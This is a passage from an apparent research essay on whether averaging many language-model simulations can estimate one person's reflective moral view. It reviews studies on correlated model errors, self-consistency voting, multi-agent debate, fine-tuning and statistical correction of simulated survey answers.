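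An optimist could use this by asking for comparisons. The simulations might be better at predicting whether reflection would move Joan up or down, or whether she would end up giving more weight to farm animals than to wild ones. A lean that affects both sides equally would cancel, but a lean may affect one side more than the other. For example, a model might exaggerate her concern for wild animals much more than her concern for pigs, which she has already written a good deal about in her letters.

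Second, the experiments were about groups. A simulated crowd can get a group's average right even if it is wrong about most of the individuals, as long as the mistakes balance out. Joan is one person, so mistakes about her can't be balanced by mistakes about other people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study which found that digital twins, simulations modelled on particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views. The success of the *Nature* simulations is therefore weaker evidence about simulating Joan than about simulating retired schoolteachers in general.

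### Effects twice their real size

The *Nature* study also contains the main objection to relying on averages. GPT-4 ranked the messages well but overestimated how much they changed people's answers. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at the Australian university QUT, puts the estimated effects at about twice the real ones. The estimates already combined the answers of many simulated respondents, and this didn't remove the exaggeration.

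A high correlation can hide an error of this kind. Suppose three messages change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, yet the predictions miss by 2, 4 and 6 points, as much as if the model had predicted no effect at all. This hardly matters to a user who wants to know which message works best, but a user who wants to know how much weight Joan would give to wild animals needs the size to be right.

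Adding human forecasts to the pool may not solve the problem either. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which supports mixing sources. But taz reports that the human forecasters also overestimated the effects, so including their forecasts would not remove the exaggeration.

An optimist can reasonably reply that a known and stable bias is easy to correct. If the model's effects are reliably twice too large, halving them turns predictions of 4, 8 and 12 into 2, 4 and 6. Averaging removes the noise, and a single adjustment can then remove much of the remaining error. On this view, a shared error is less of a threat than it sounds, because its regularity makes it possible to measure.

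Measuring the bias requires observed human outcomes. The researchers could discover the factor of two only because real people had taken part in the 70 experiments. More elaborate corrections also need human data. For example, the further training that Kolluri, Wu and colleagues describe in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* used 2.9 million responses from real participants. For a correction to work, the bias must also be similar on the new questions. A factor learned from American survey experiments might be wrong for a field experiment or for another country.

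Joan's questionnaire offers a partial way to do this. The user could hide twenty of her answers, simulate them from the rest of her record, and compare the two sets. If the simulated answers were about 12 points too high each time, subtracting 12 would be a reasonable correction for other questions about her present opinions. To apply the same correction to her reflective view, the user would have to assume that the model's answers are still 12 points too high after simulating years of further thought. Testing that assumption would require the recorded conclusions of people who had actually done such reflection on the same kind of question.

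## The case that one model's prior survives any number of draws

Without such records, a user who simulates Joan has only the draws as evidence. Sceptics about single-model ensembles think this is worse than it looks, because the draws are direct evidence about the model and only indirect evidence about Joan.

With a fixed prompt, every draw is a sample from the same probability distribution, so more draws give a more precise estimate of that distribution's mean. Suppose the distribution for Joan has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. After 100 draws, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 58 to 62. After 10,000 draws, it runs from 59.8 to 60.2. Neither interval is near 30. The intervals correctly describe uncertainty about the model's mean, but a user who reads them as uncertainty about Joan will grow more confident with every batch of draws while learning almost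 nothing more about her.

The right answer may well be among the 10,000 draws. If the draws follow a bell curve, about 13 of them will be at 30 or below. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish coverage, the chance that at least one draw is correct, from selection, which is picking that draw out. Coverage keeps rising with more draws, whereas a vote settles within a few dozen. A programmer can solve the selection problem by running every candidate program against tests and keeping one that passes, but nobody has a test that would pick out the low draws about Joan.

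### Thirty agents that barely beat one

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's error comes from its distribution being centred in the wrong place. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured that for Fermi questions, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions, with about 350 answers per model to most questions, all given before any run was shown another's answer. They expressed errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12–34% of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%.

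With that many answers, one can separate a model's typical error on a question from the scatter around it. For the median model, the typical errors accounted for 90.6% of the variance in error across questions. Averaging can reduce only the other 9.4%. Removing all of it would lower the root-mean-square error by at most about 5%, because that error scales with the square root of the variance.

The researchers then averaged the answers of up to thirty agents (separate runs of the same model) on a logarithmic scale. A team of thirty had 1.7% less error than a single agent for the median model and 5.4% less for the model that gained most. To see how much teams would help if their agents' errors didn't tend to go in the same direction, the researchers kept the size of every error but randomized its sign, making each model as likely to be too high as too low on any question. Teams of thirty would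 then have cut the error by 74–79%.

Some of the shared error seems to come from a prior. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if something pulled their guesses towards about a million. But for the median model, this pull explained only 17% of the question-level error, and most of the rest was specific to individual questions.

This makes a shared error hard to fix with one adjustment. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction on questions with known answers and applied it to questions they had held back. The correction removed the models' overall bias and raised the median gain for a team of thirty from 1.5% to 4.3%, but it left the question-level component unchanged. A correction learned from Joan's hidden questionnaire answers could likewise fix the average and leave the answer about wild animals far off.

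The size of the gain varies with the task. On 15 questions about how many objects a container holds, thirty combined runs of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 21.7% less error than a single run. The model's answers to each question varied widely, and only about a fifth of the variance was shared. Huang found contradictory yes-or-no answers in moral dilemmas, which suggests that simulations of Joan might also be noisy enough to gain that much, at least if the user varies the form of the question. So the 1.7% figure shouldn't be carried over to moral simulation.

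### Letting the agents argue

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether debate reduces the error that remains after averaging. They gave teams of five agents two rounds in which each agent read its teammates' answers and could revise its own. The typical disagreement within a team fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended up giving the same number on at least half the questions. But the median change in question-level error was only −0.9%. Averaging and debate together lowered the error by 2.1% compared with one agent, and required generating fifteen answers instead of one.

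Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's achieved at least the same small gain, and they disagreed more afterward. So the improvement probably came from reconsidering and the agreement from seeing peers' answers. However, the software misread some answers before showing them to teammates. Excluding the affected teams did not change the results for single-model teams but undermined those for debates between different models, and the researchers draw no conclusion about those debates.

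*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, gives a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, each agent has some degree of belief in the right answer and updates it after seeing its peers' answers. A particular debate can raise or lower that belief, but its expected value does not change from round to round, so most of the gain comes from the vote. The result requires a symmetry condition, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains as each agent's belief being equal to the average belief of the agents it listens to. The same paper describes a rival analysis by Hu and colleagues, which proves that debate can beat a vote under other conditions.

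One way to break the symmetry is to let the agents report how confident they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents are more confident when they are right, debate raises the expected belief in the right answer. It also recommends starting from more varied answers, which improves the chance of success before the debate begins. Both remedies are hard to trust for five simulated Joans from one model, because they have the same prior and nobody can check whether the model is more confident when it is right about her. Group discussion may also work differently for moral dilemmas than for Fermi questions.

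### Hotter sampling, new prompts and mixed teams

Making the draws more random did no better. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the typical disagreement more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by at most about 1%.

Changing how the agents worked looked more promising. Instead of the usual instructions, each agent got one of five problem-solving templates, such as setting a lower and an upper bound or starting from a known quantity of the same kind. Team error fell by 4.6%, and the question-level component also fell. The improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the six prompt variations they had tried, so the result is only tentative.

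In another variation, the agents listed the factors to multiply and a calculator did the multiplication. This added about half an order of magnitude to the error, because the agents had been choosing the wrong factors, which a calculator can't correct.

The most reliable gain came from combining different models. A mixed team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models' single-model teams. But among 4,928 possible mixtures, none was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model (one was when the team's answer was the median). The members' accuracy predicted a mixed team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors hardly mattered. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for competition mathematics, where a second model's reasoning could improve on a weaker model's vote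 but had no established advantage over using the more accurate model alone. In Joan's case, nobody knows which model is the most accurate.

These experiments did not test the kind of system most likely to be used for simulated reflection. The 15 models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, 11 of them had fewer than 15 billion, and none was a leading commercial system. They answered with their reasoning modes switched off and under a length limit. A simulated reflector would presumably reason at length, which might change both its typical answer and how much its answers vary. All the questions also had numerical answers, and some of the official answers were doubtful, though removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged made little difference.

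### The same wrong answer sixteen times

A model can also get a question of fact wrong in the same way every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 random samples at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. For example, when asked which widely used structural metal is the lightest, the model kept answering aluminium, as do many blogs and informal articles. The correct answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues think such misconceptions may have entered the training data, but they offer only case studies, and confirming this would require access to the full data.

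They counted these errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the smallest Llama model made 1,124 self-consistent errors and 23,560 others. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, made 3,819 self-consistent errors and 8,165 others. The larger model made fewer than half as many errors overall, but the self-consistent share rose from about 5% to 32%. In the Qwen family the share rose from 7% to 29%. Scaling up mainly removed the errors that varied between samples, which are the easiest to correct by a vote.

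The definition is also so strict that the counts leave out many of the mistakes voting can't repair. If a model gives the same wrong answer 12 times out of 16, a vote would still pick that answer, but the error does not count as self-consistent.

These errors are also hard to spot from the model's own behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector, scoring each by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, the detector closest to what a user of an ensemble would do, groups the samples by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of possible error. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, it scored 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. Detectors based on the probability of the text, or on asking the model whether its answer was true, also did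 much worse on self-consistent errors.

The fourth kind of detector, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, held up best but still fell from 0.93 to 0.79. Adding the internal activity of a second model that had read the same answer raised it to 0.85. This worked partly because models often differ in their self-consistent errors. In a comparison of one Qwen model with five others, each of the five shared at most 28.7% of the Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

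### Why voting works on arithmetic

The well-known success of self-consistency is evidence against these arguments. The method samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over forty. That gain of 17.9 points would be impossible if one model's draws were always wrong on the same problems.

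Voting can help because different correct solutions to a sum arrive at the same number, while mistakes can lead almost anywhere. If a model is right only 30% of the time but spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer is still more than four times as common as any wrong one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish slips in reasoning, which differ from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which make every sample fail in the same way. Voting helps with the slips but not with the gaps, they argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a synthesis of other people's experiments. They admit that they can't tell beforehand which sort of error a task will produce.

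Voting does worse on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares votes over 64 samples with single answers on difficult science questions. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. The overall score may not have fallen, since a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

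Althoubi also addresses the setting missing from the Fermi study, by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their samples right, from 37% to 14% on average over the comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the mathematics benchmark a vote over eight samples fixed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned. That is far better than the Fermi teams did, so draws from one model are not always nearly worthless.

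Simulating Joan takes some reasoning, and averaging can correct mistakes in it. A draw might forget that she eats meat, or misjudge what an intervention in nature would do, but other draws would outvote it. The central difficulty, however, is that her record never mentions wild animals, and careful reasoning can't recover information that isn't there. Correct solutions to a sum must also agree, whereas two thoughtful arguments from Joan's letters could reach opposite conclusions about starving fledglings. If forty draws agree anyway, the model's prior could easily be the reason.

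### When facts about Joan move the centre

Sceptics do not have to deny that a persona prompt can help. It changes the distribution that the draws come from, which more draws can't do. A crude way to picture this is to treat the model's centre as a weighted average:

centre = (1 − w) × prior + w × what the record suggests

Here w is the weight the model gives to Joan's record. Suppose the prior is 70, the record suggests 30, and w is 0.25, so the centre is 60. If the user adds a letter in which Joan describes finding a starving fledgling and leaving it alone because "that's how it goes", w might rise to 0.75, which would move the centre to 40 and cut the shared error from 30 points to 10.

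This works only if the letter is relevant to the question and the model interprets it roughly as Joan would on reflection. Suppose the model instead took the letter as a sign of tenderness towards birds, so that the record seemed to suggest 80. The same increase in w would then move the centre to 77.5, and every draw would be further from the truth than before. The model might also adjust in the right direction but too far in response to the letter, much as GPT-4 predicted effects roughly twice as large as the real ones in survey experiments.

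Other additions to the prompt only increase the spread. Suppose the user asks the model to invent more details about Joan's life in each draw, and it gives her a birdwatching husband in half the draws and a brother who farms in the other half. If the husband adds 10 points and the brother subtracts 10, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 14 and the mean is still 60. The invented relatives come from the model's idea of what a retired schoolteacher is like, so they contain no new information about her. Averaging removes the extra spread, and the user gets the same 60 as before.

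Changing the order in which the simulated Joan reads the ecologists and the utilitarians also adds no facts about her. It might still help if it changes how the model reasons, and the closest evidence for that is the 4.6% gain from the five problem-solving templates. Adding real facts doesn't always help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič added a fixed list of reference values to the calculator prompt, the estimates got worse. They suggest providing facts chosen for the particular question, an approach that still needs testing. A relevant letter from Joan would provide such facts.

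Giving the model more text doesn't automatically help either. On long inputs, voting over samples amplifies errors that depend on where the relevant passage appears, as Byerly (2024) found in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*. If the fledgling letter is in the middle of two hundred pages, the model may miss it in every draw. Shuffling the letters between draws would at least keep it from being in the middle every time.

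Many draws are still useful for measuring how much a given letter matters. If the standard deviation is 10, a hundred draws with the letter and a hundred without it would clearly show a shift of 5 points. The user could then take the letters with the largest effects to Joan and ask whether the model has understood them.

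## The case for building independence into the ensemble

Asking Joan about her letters brings in evidence from outside the model. Supporters of the third position want to build that kind of evidence into the ensemble from the start, by finding or training members that make different errors or by anchoring them to the answers of real people.

### Choosing models that complement one another

Turkmen and colleagues, who derived the error floor for equally correlated models, found that the simplest plan, choosing models for low error correlation instead of high accuracy, fails if a user takes it literally. They also proved that if models erred independently, the best team of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones, so correlation is the only reason to choose a different team.

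Their procedure builds a team one model at a time. Each step adds the model that contributes most to what the team's answers reveal about the right answer. If the models' errors are unrelated to whether the right answer is yes or no, that contribution equals

what the candidate's answers reveal about the right answer − overlap between its answers and the team's + overlap between its errors and the team's

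Each term measures mutual information, or how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The last term has a plus sign, even though the method is meant to avoid shared mistakes, because a decision rule can exploit any predictable pattern in the errors. For example, if two models are never wrong on the same yes-or-no question, they are right whenever they agree.

The main test used 12 models and 4,183 medical exam questions, each converted into two yes-or-no questions. Turkmen and colleagues first checked their hidden-score model, known as a Gaussian copula, against the real errors. It closely reproduced how often any given number of models failed together, so the error floor probably exists in practice. They then used 80% of the questions to choose teams and learn a decision rule, and tested both on the other 20%.

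Five models chosen by the procedure had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A cruder procedure that left out the last term favoured models that differed from one another and selected some that were right only 66% to 71% of the time. Its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The first procedure's five models were also diverse, coming from four developers, but the least accurate was right 73% of the time.

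These gains are small. In one run, the best single model, GPT-5-chat, was right 83.1% of the time, and adding four carefully chosen models improved on that by about half a percentage point. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, a chosen set of six models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. Using all 13 models raised the error rate to about 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the decision rule had about 8,000 labelled questions from which to learn what each pattern meant.

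The need for so many labels is a serious problem for Joan. Her questionnaire might supply a few dozen, all describing her present opinions. Two models that make unrelated mistakes about what she thinks today could still make the same mistake about what she would think after long reflection.

### Models that have read different books

Choosing well among existing models can't correct an error that all of them share. A more ambitious approach is to train a model on text that lacks the likely source of the error.

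*ProgressGym* (2024) applied this idea to morality, using nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models, but it treats the models as a sequence rather than an ensemble. One benchmark tests whether an algorithm can follow values as they change, and another tests whether it can predict the next change. A third concerns the feedback loop in which people and AI systems alter each other's values. The project aims to keep AI from locking in today's moral blind spots.

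Several newer models have a strict cutoff date. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one for Classical Chinese.

Telling a current model to play somebody from 1913 is no substitute for training a model on historical text, because the prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*. Modern material can also leak into historical models during training. Some learned to follow instructions from a modern language model, which may have passed on some of its outlook. TypewriterLM's developers avoided that. To check the cutoff, they measured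 how surprising descriptions of historical events were to various models. Later events were more surprising to models with a historical cutoff, while a modern Llama model showed little change over time.

That test concerns knowledge, and there is less evidence about moral outlook. *Lüshi-1840* warns that its model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, including views that are offensive today. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people guess whether a model would call contested situations good, bad or neither. Some were assigned Talkie and others GPT-5.5. Talkie did more than GPT-5.5 to weaken the common belief that past generations were more moral than the present one. This suggests that the two models' moral verdicts were noticeably different. But no modern model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff, and the researchers stress that a conversation with Talkie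 does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

So historical models probably make different moral errors, but many of these are the errors of another period. Suppose Joan's reflective view is 30, five current models estimate it at 60, and a 1913 model estimates it at 0. Adding the old model moves the mean from 60 to 50, which is closer to her view. This is luck, because the old model's answer isn't based on anything about Joan. If her reflective view were 80, adding the same model would make the estimate worse. Opposite prejudices cancel only when the truth lies between them, at the right distance from each.

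There are practical obstacles as well. Talkie is worse than leading models at staying coherent in long conversations, which makes it a poor candidate for simulating long reflection. The basic Polish model only continues text, so a user can't instruct it to reason as Joan. The Polish and Chinese models are both historical, so comparing them with current English models can't separate the effect of language from the effect of period. All of these collections were also written by people, so if people in all periods have given too little thought to starving fledglings, a model trained on any of them could have the same gap.

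### Training on what people answered

Changing what a model reads gives it a different prior but doesn't tie it to particular people. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can do that. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset from 210 social science experiments with 400,491 American participants. Each example contains a participant's demographic profile, the material they saw, the question they were asked and their answer. The researchers trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

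The first measure was the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters cut this distance from 0.205 to 0.151 on experiments the model had never seen, which beat GPT-4o's 0.174. Before fine-tuning, the model did no better than guesses spread evenly over the answer scale, which would have scored 0.203. A resample of the human answers would score about 0.125, so fine-tuning achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

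However, the model's average accuracy in predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5, on a measure where 100 is perfect and the evenly spread guesses score 61.2. A model can get better at matching the distribution of answers while getting worse at predicting individuals. Suppose a third of the people with a given profile answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that always predicts 4 misses by 0.67 points on average but gets the distribution badly wrong, while one that picks 3, 4 or 5 at random gets the distribution right but misses by 0.89.

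Joan is an individual, so the second measure, accuracy, matters more for her. Another kind of training did better on it. The researchers trained the model to prefer a participant's real answer over a different answer that someone else had given to the same question. Accuracy rose to 74.0, while the distance between distributions fell only to 0.181. The gain in accuracy of about one point is modest for such a large body of human data.

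Training the Qwen model to give reasons as well as answers made it perform worse on both measures in new experiments than training it on answers alone. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasons used in training after seeing each participant's answer. A simulated reflector depends heavily on its reasoning, and explanations invented after the fact may teach it little about how people reach their views.

Fine-tuning also doesn't make the members of an ensemble independent. It moves a model's typical answer, ideally towards the truth. If a user fine-tunes five models on the same 210 experiments, all five may share the errors caused by gaps in that data. The participants were all American, and the questions had fixed answers. People taking a survey also tend to answer quickly, so this training anchors a model to unreflective opinion.

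### Correcting the answers afterwards

A user can instead correct the language model's output without changing the model itself. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a small separate model to do this. It receives the question, a description of the respondent and a list of simulated answers, and learns to predict the real respondent's answer.

They tried this on two collections of US survey answers, Twin-2K-500 and OpinionQA, and on EEDI, a set of school mathematics questions. For predictions about individuals (in EEDI, groups of students with similar profiles), the simulated answers came from eight language models. The table gives the average error, which is comparable only within a row.

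| Dataset | One GPT-4o answer, uncorrected | Correction without simulated answers | Correction with the mean of eight models | Correction with all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 58.5 | 47.6 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| OpinionQA | 89.0 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 65.3 |
| EEDI | 34.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.1 |

The full method was best on all three datasets, but the small model achieved much of the improvement on two of them without simulated answers. In that column, the model was trained on other human answers and saw only the question and the respondent's profile. It achieved about three quarters of the total improvement on Twin-2K-500 and nearly all of it on EEDI. On two datasets, adding the mean of eight language models was no better than leaving the language models out.

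The simulations helped more when the goal was to predict a whole population's average answer. On Twin-2K-500, the correction raised the error from 62.0 to 67.4 without simulated answers, but brought it down to 34.7 with answers from fifty simulated respondents. Only 105 questions were available for this task, so there was less human data to learn from.

Using the whole list of answers also beat using its mean. Jiang and Liu explain this with a theorem that, with unlimited training data, the best correction based on the full list can never do worse than the best one based on a summary of it. For example, eight answers of 50 have the same mean as four answers of 20 and four of 80, so the mean doesn't show whether the models agreed. That information is useful if people tend to respond differently to questions that split the models. Someone who has human answers to learn from therefore has reason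 to hesitate before averaging.

The test was fairly easy because Jiang and Liu divided each dataset at random, so the same respondent or question could appear in both the training and test portions. Joan's reflective view of wild animals would be a much harder test.

### How many people a model is worth

Human answers can also show how far to trust an uncorrected model. Suppose 40% of a population would say yes to a question, but simulated respondents say yes 60% of the time. As with the draws about Joan, adding more of them narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure until it excludes the right one. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, work out when to stop adding simulated respondents.

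Their method starts with questions that real people have already answered. It finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals, slightly widened for safety, still cover the human average on nearly all of those questions. After an adjustment for the widening, this number estimates how many real respondents would be as informative as the model. If the gap were always 40% against 60%, the estimate would in theory be about 23 people, because a poll of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 points.

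Huang and colleagues compare a language model to a call centre staffed by a small hidden group of real people. Someone who calls thousands of times learns precisely what the staff think, but nothing more about the public. On US opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models they tested. A poll of 58 people on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. On school mathematics, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer.

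This warning is more useful than the effective number, which compares correlated draws with independent draws from the same sort of source. Fifty draws could be as informative as fifty independent ones and still be only as informative as very few people. But the method measures how well a model represents a population, not one person like Joan. Its guarantee also holds only on average, over new questions drawn from the same pool as the calibration questions.

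### Substitutes for an answer nobody has

The hardest problem for the third position is that nobody has observed the end of idealized reflection, so its answers aren't known. Choosing complementary models, fine-tuning on human responses and correcting simulated answers all require questions with known answers. Training a model on different text doesn't, but without known answers a user can't tell whether the new model's errors offset the old ones. The best available option may be to learn from shorter or messier kinds of reflection and argue that the lessons carry over.

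Deliberative polls are one possible source of labels for choosing, training or correcting models. The organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and let them question experts and argue in small groups, often over a weekend. They then survey the same people again. A user could give a model each participant's profile and first answers, ask it to predict the second answers, and use the real second answers as labels.

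Some of the apparent changes of mind would be noise, because people do not always repeat their answers. Jiang and Liu cite a figure of about 80% for how well a person's answers match when they are asked the same question again. The user would therefore need a comparison group that answered twice without deliberating in between. Participants may also change their answers because of a persuasive neighbour or a slanted briefing, and a model that learned from those changes would be learning about conformity.

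A weekend is also very short next to the reflection Joan's simulation is supposed to cover. A user most needs to know how the model's error changes with the length of the deliberation. Suppose, with invented figures, that simulations overshoot people's real views by 2 points after a day of deliberation, 5 after a weekend and 9 after a month. A correction fitted to weekends would be too small for a month, and nobody could say what it should be for a thousand years. If the overshoot stayed at 5 points, extrapolation would be easier to defend, but it would still rest on a guess about everything beyond a month.

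Changes of mind over a lifetime cover much longer periods. Panel surveys return to the same people for years or decades, and Joan's letters are dated, so a user could give a model everything she wrote before she was forty and ask it to predict what she thought at seventy. But Joan may have changed her views because she fell ill, married a farmer or followed the fashion, rather than because she thought hard about them. Asking people which changes they endorse would help to separate these cases, although most of us are tempted to think our latest view is the wisest.

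A current model has an unfair advantage in this test because it has read about how public opinion moved in the meantime. Models with a cutoff date may be more valuable for this test than as members of an ensemble. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. The 2004 version could try to predict how a panel member's moral views would change by 2024 without having read anything about the intervening years. The prediction benchmark in *ProgressGym* is a related test, but it concerns the values of whole societies.

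Tests like these are better at ruling models out than at approving them. If a model can't predict where people end up after a weekend of argument, there is little reason to trust its prediction of where Joan would end up after centuries of it, but a model that passes might still fail over the longer period. The same data would also show whether two models misjudge the same people's changes of mind in the same direction. That error correlation would be much closer to the one a user needs when choosing simulations of Joan than any measured on medical exams.

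## How often different language models make the same mistake

No study seems to have measured that correlation on changes of moral opinion, but several have measured it on tests with answer keys. Their results bear on the first point dividing the three positions, whether models from different developers err independently enough for averaging to work.

### Agreeing on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They excluded all other questions, since good models agree partly because both are right. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford.

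Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts the chance rate at about 13%, but the models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

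Models share errors partly because they have common origins. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. The best models from five different developers may therefore share errors unusually often.

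Different brand names don't guarantee different models either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions in the Helm test, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Their third dataset comes closer to a moral judgment, because no answer key can settle how well somebody fits a job. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as its error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating goes into every model's error. If the researchers rated a candidate 2 points too low, all twenty models would appear 2 points more generous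 than they were.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often their accuracies alone would make them agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both would be right on 64% and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, the score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to all the options, not just their top choices.

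The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend also appeared when they counted only each model's top choices, so stronger models' greater confidence doesn't fully explain it. An alternative measure, based on the distance between probability distributions, showed no clear trend.

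The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, than among base models. For example, a Falcon model and a Llama model of similar accuracy scored 0.04 as base models and 0.17 after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may tune their models on similar datasets. They doubt that a new architecture would be enough to restore diversity, although an instruction-tuned Falcon model with a different architecture, Mamba, scored only 0.07 against the same Llama model. A model that simulates Joan's reflection has to follow the instruction to reason as she would, so it will normally be instruction-tuned.

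### How many votes a panel holds

The nine models that reached 72% accuracy instead of the expected 94% came from seven families. Kohli gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

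Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes.

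Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Althoubi found that reasoning also made two wrong answers from the same model more likely to match. These results are a concern for simulated reflection, which relies on reasoning, although a quick classification task is weak evidence about how models handle a long moral argument.

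Kohli estimates that human panels on three such datasets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison is biased in the humans' favor. Kohli drew ten labels per sentence pair from the pooled answers without tracking individual annotators, so one person's habits could not carry over from pair to pair. The same pool also defined the correct answers, so if most people misread a sentence, the models that read it properly were marked wrong. The figures therefore show only that people's answers scatter more around their own majority, and can't show whether people share fewer errors than models do.

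A larger panel at Amazon had a similar effective number of votes, but voting worked better. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The errors of these 21 judges correlated at 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote matched the reference labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

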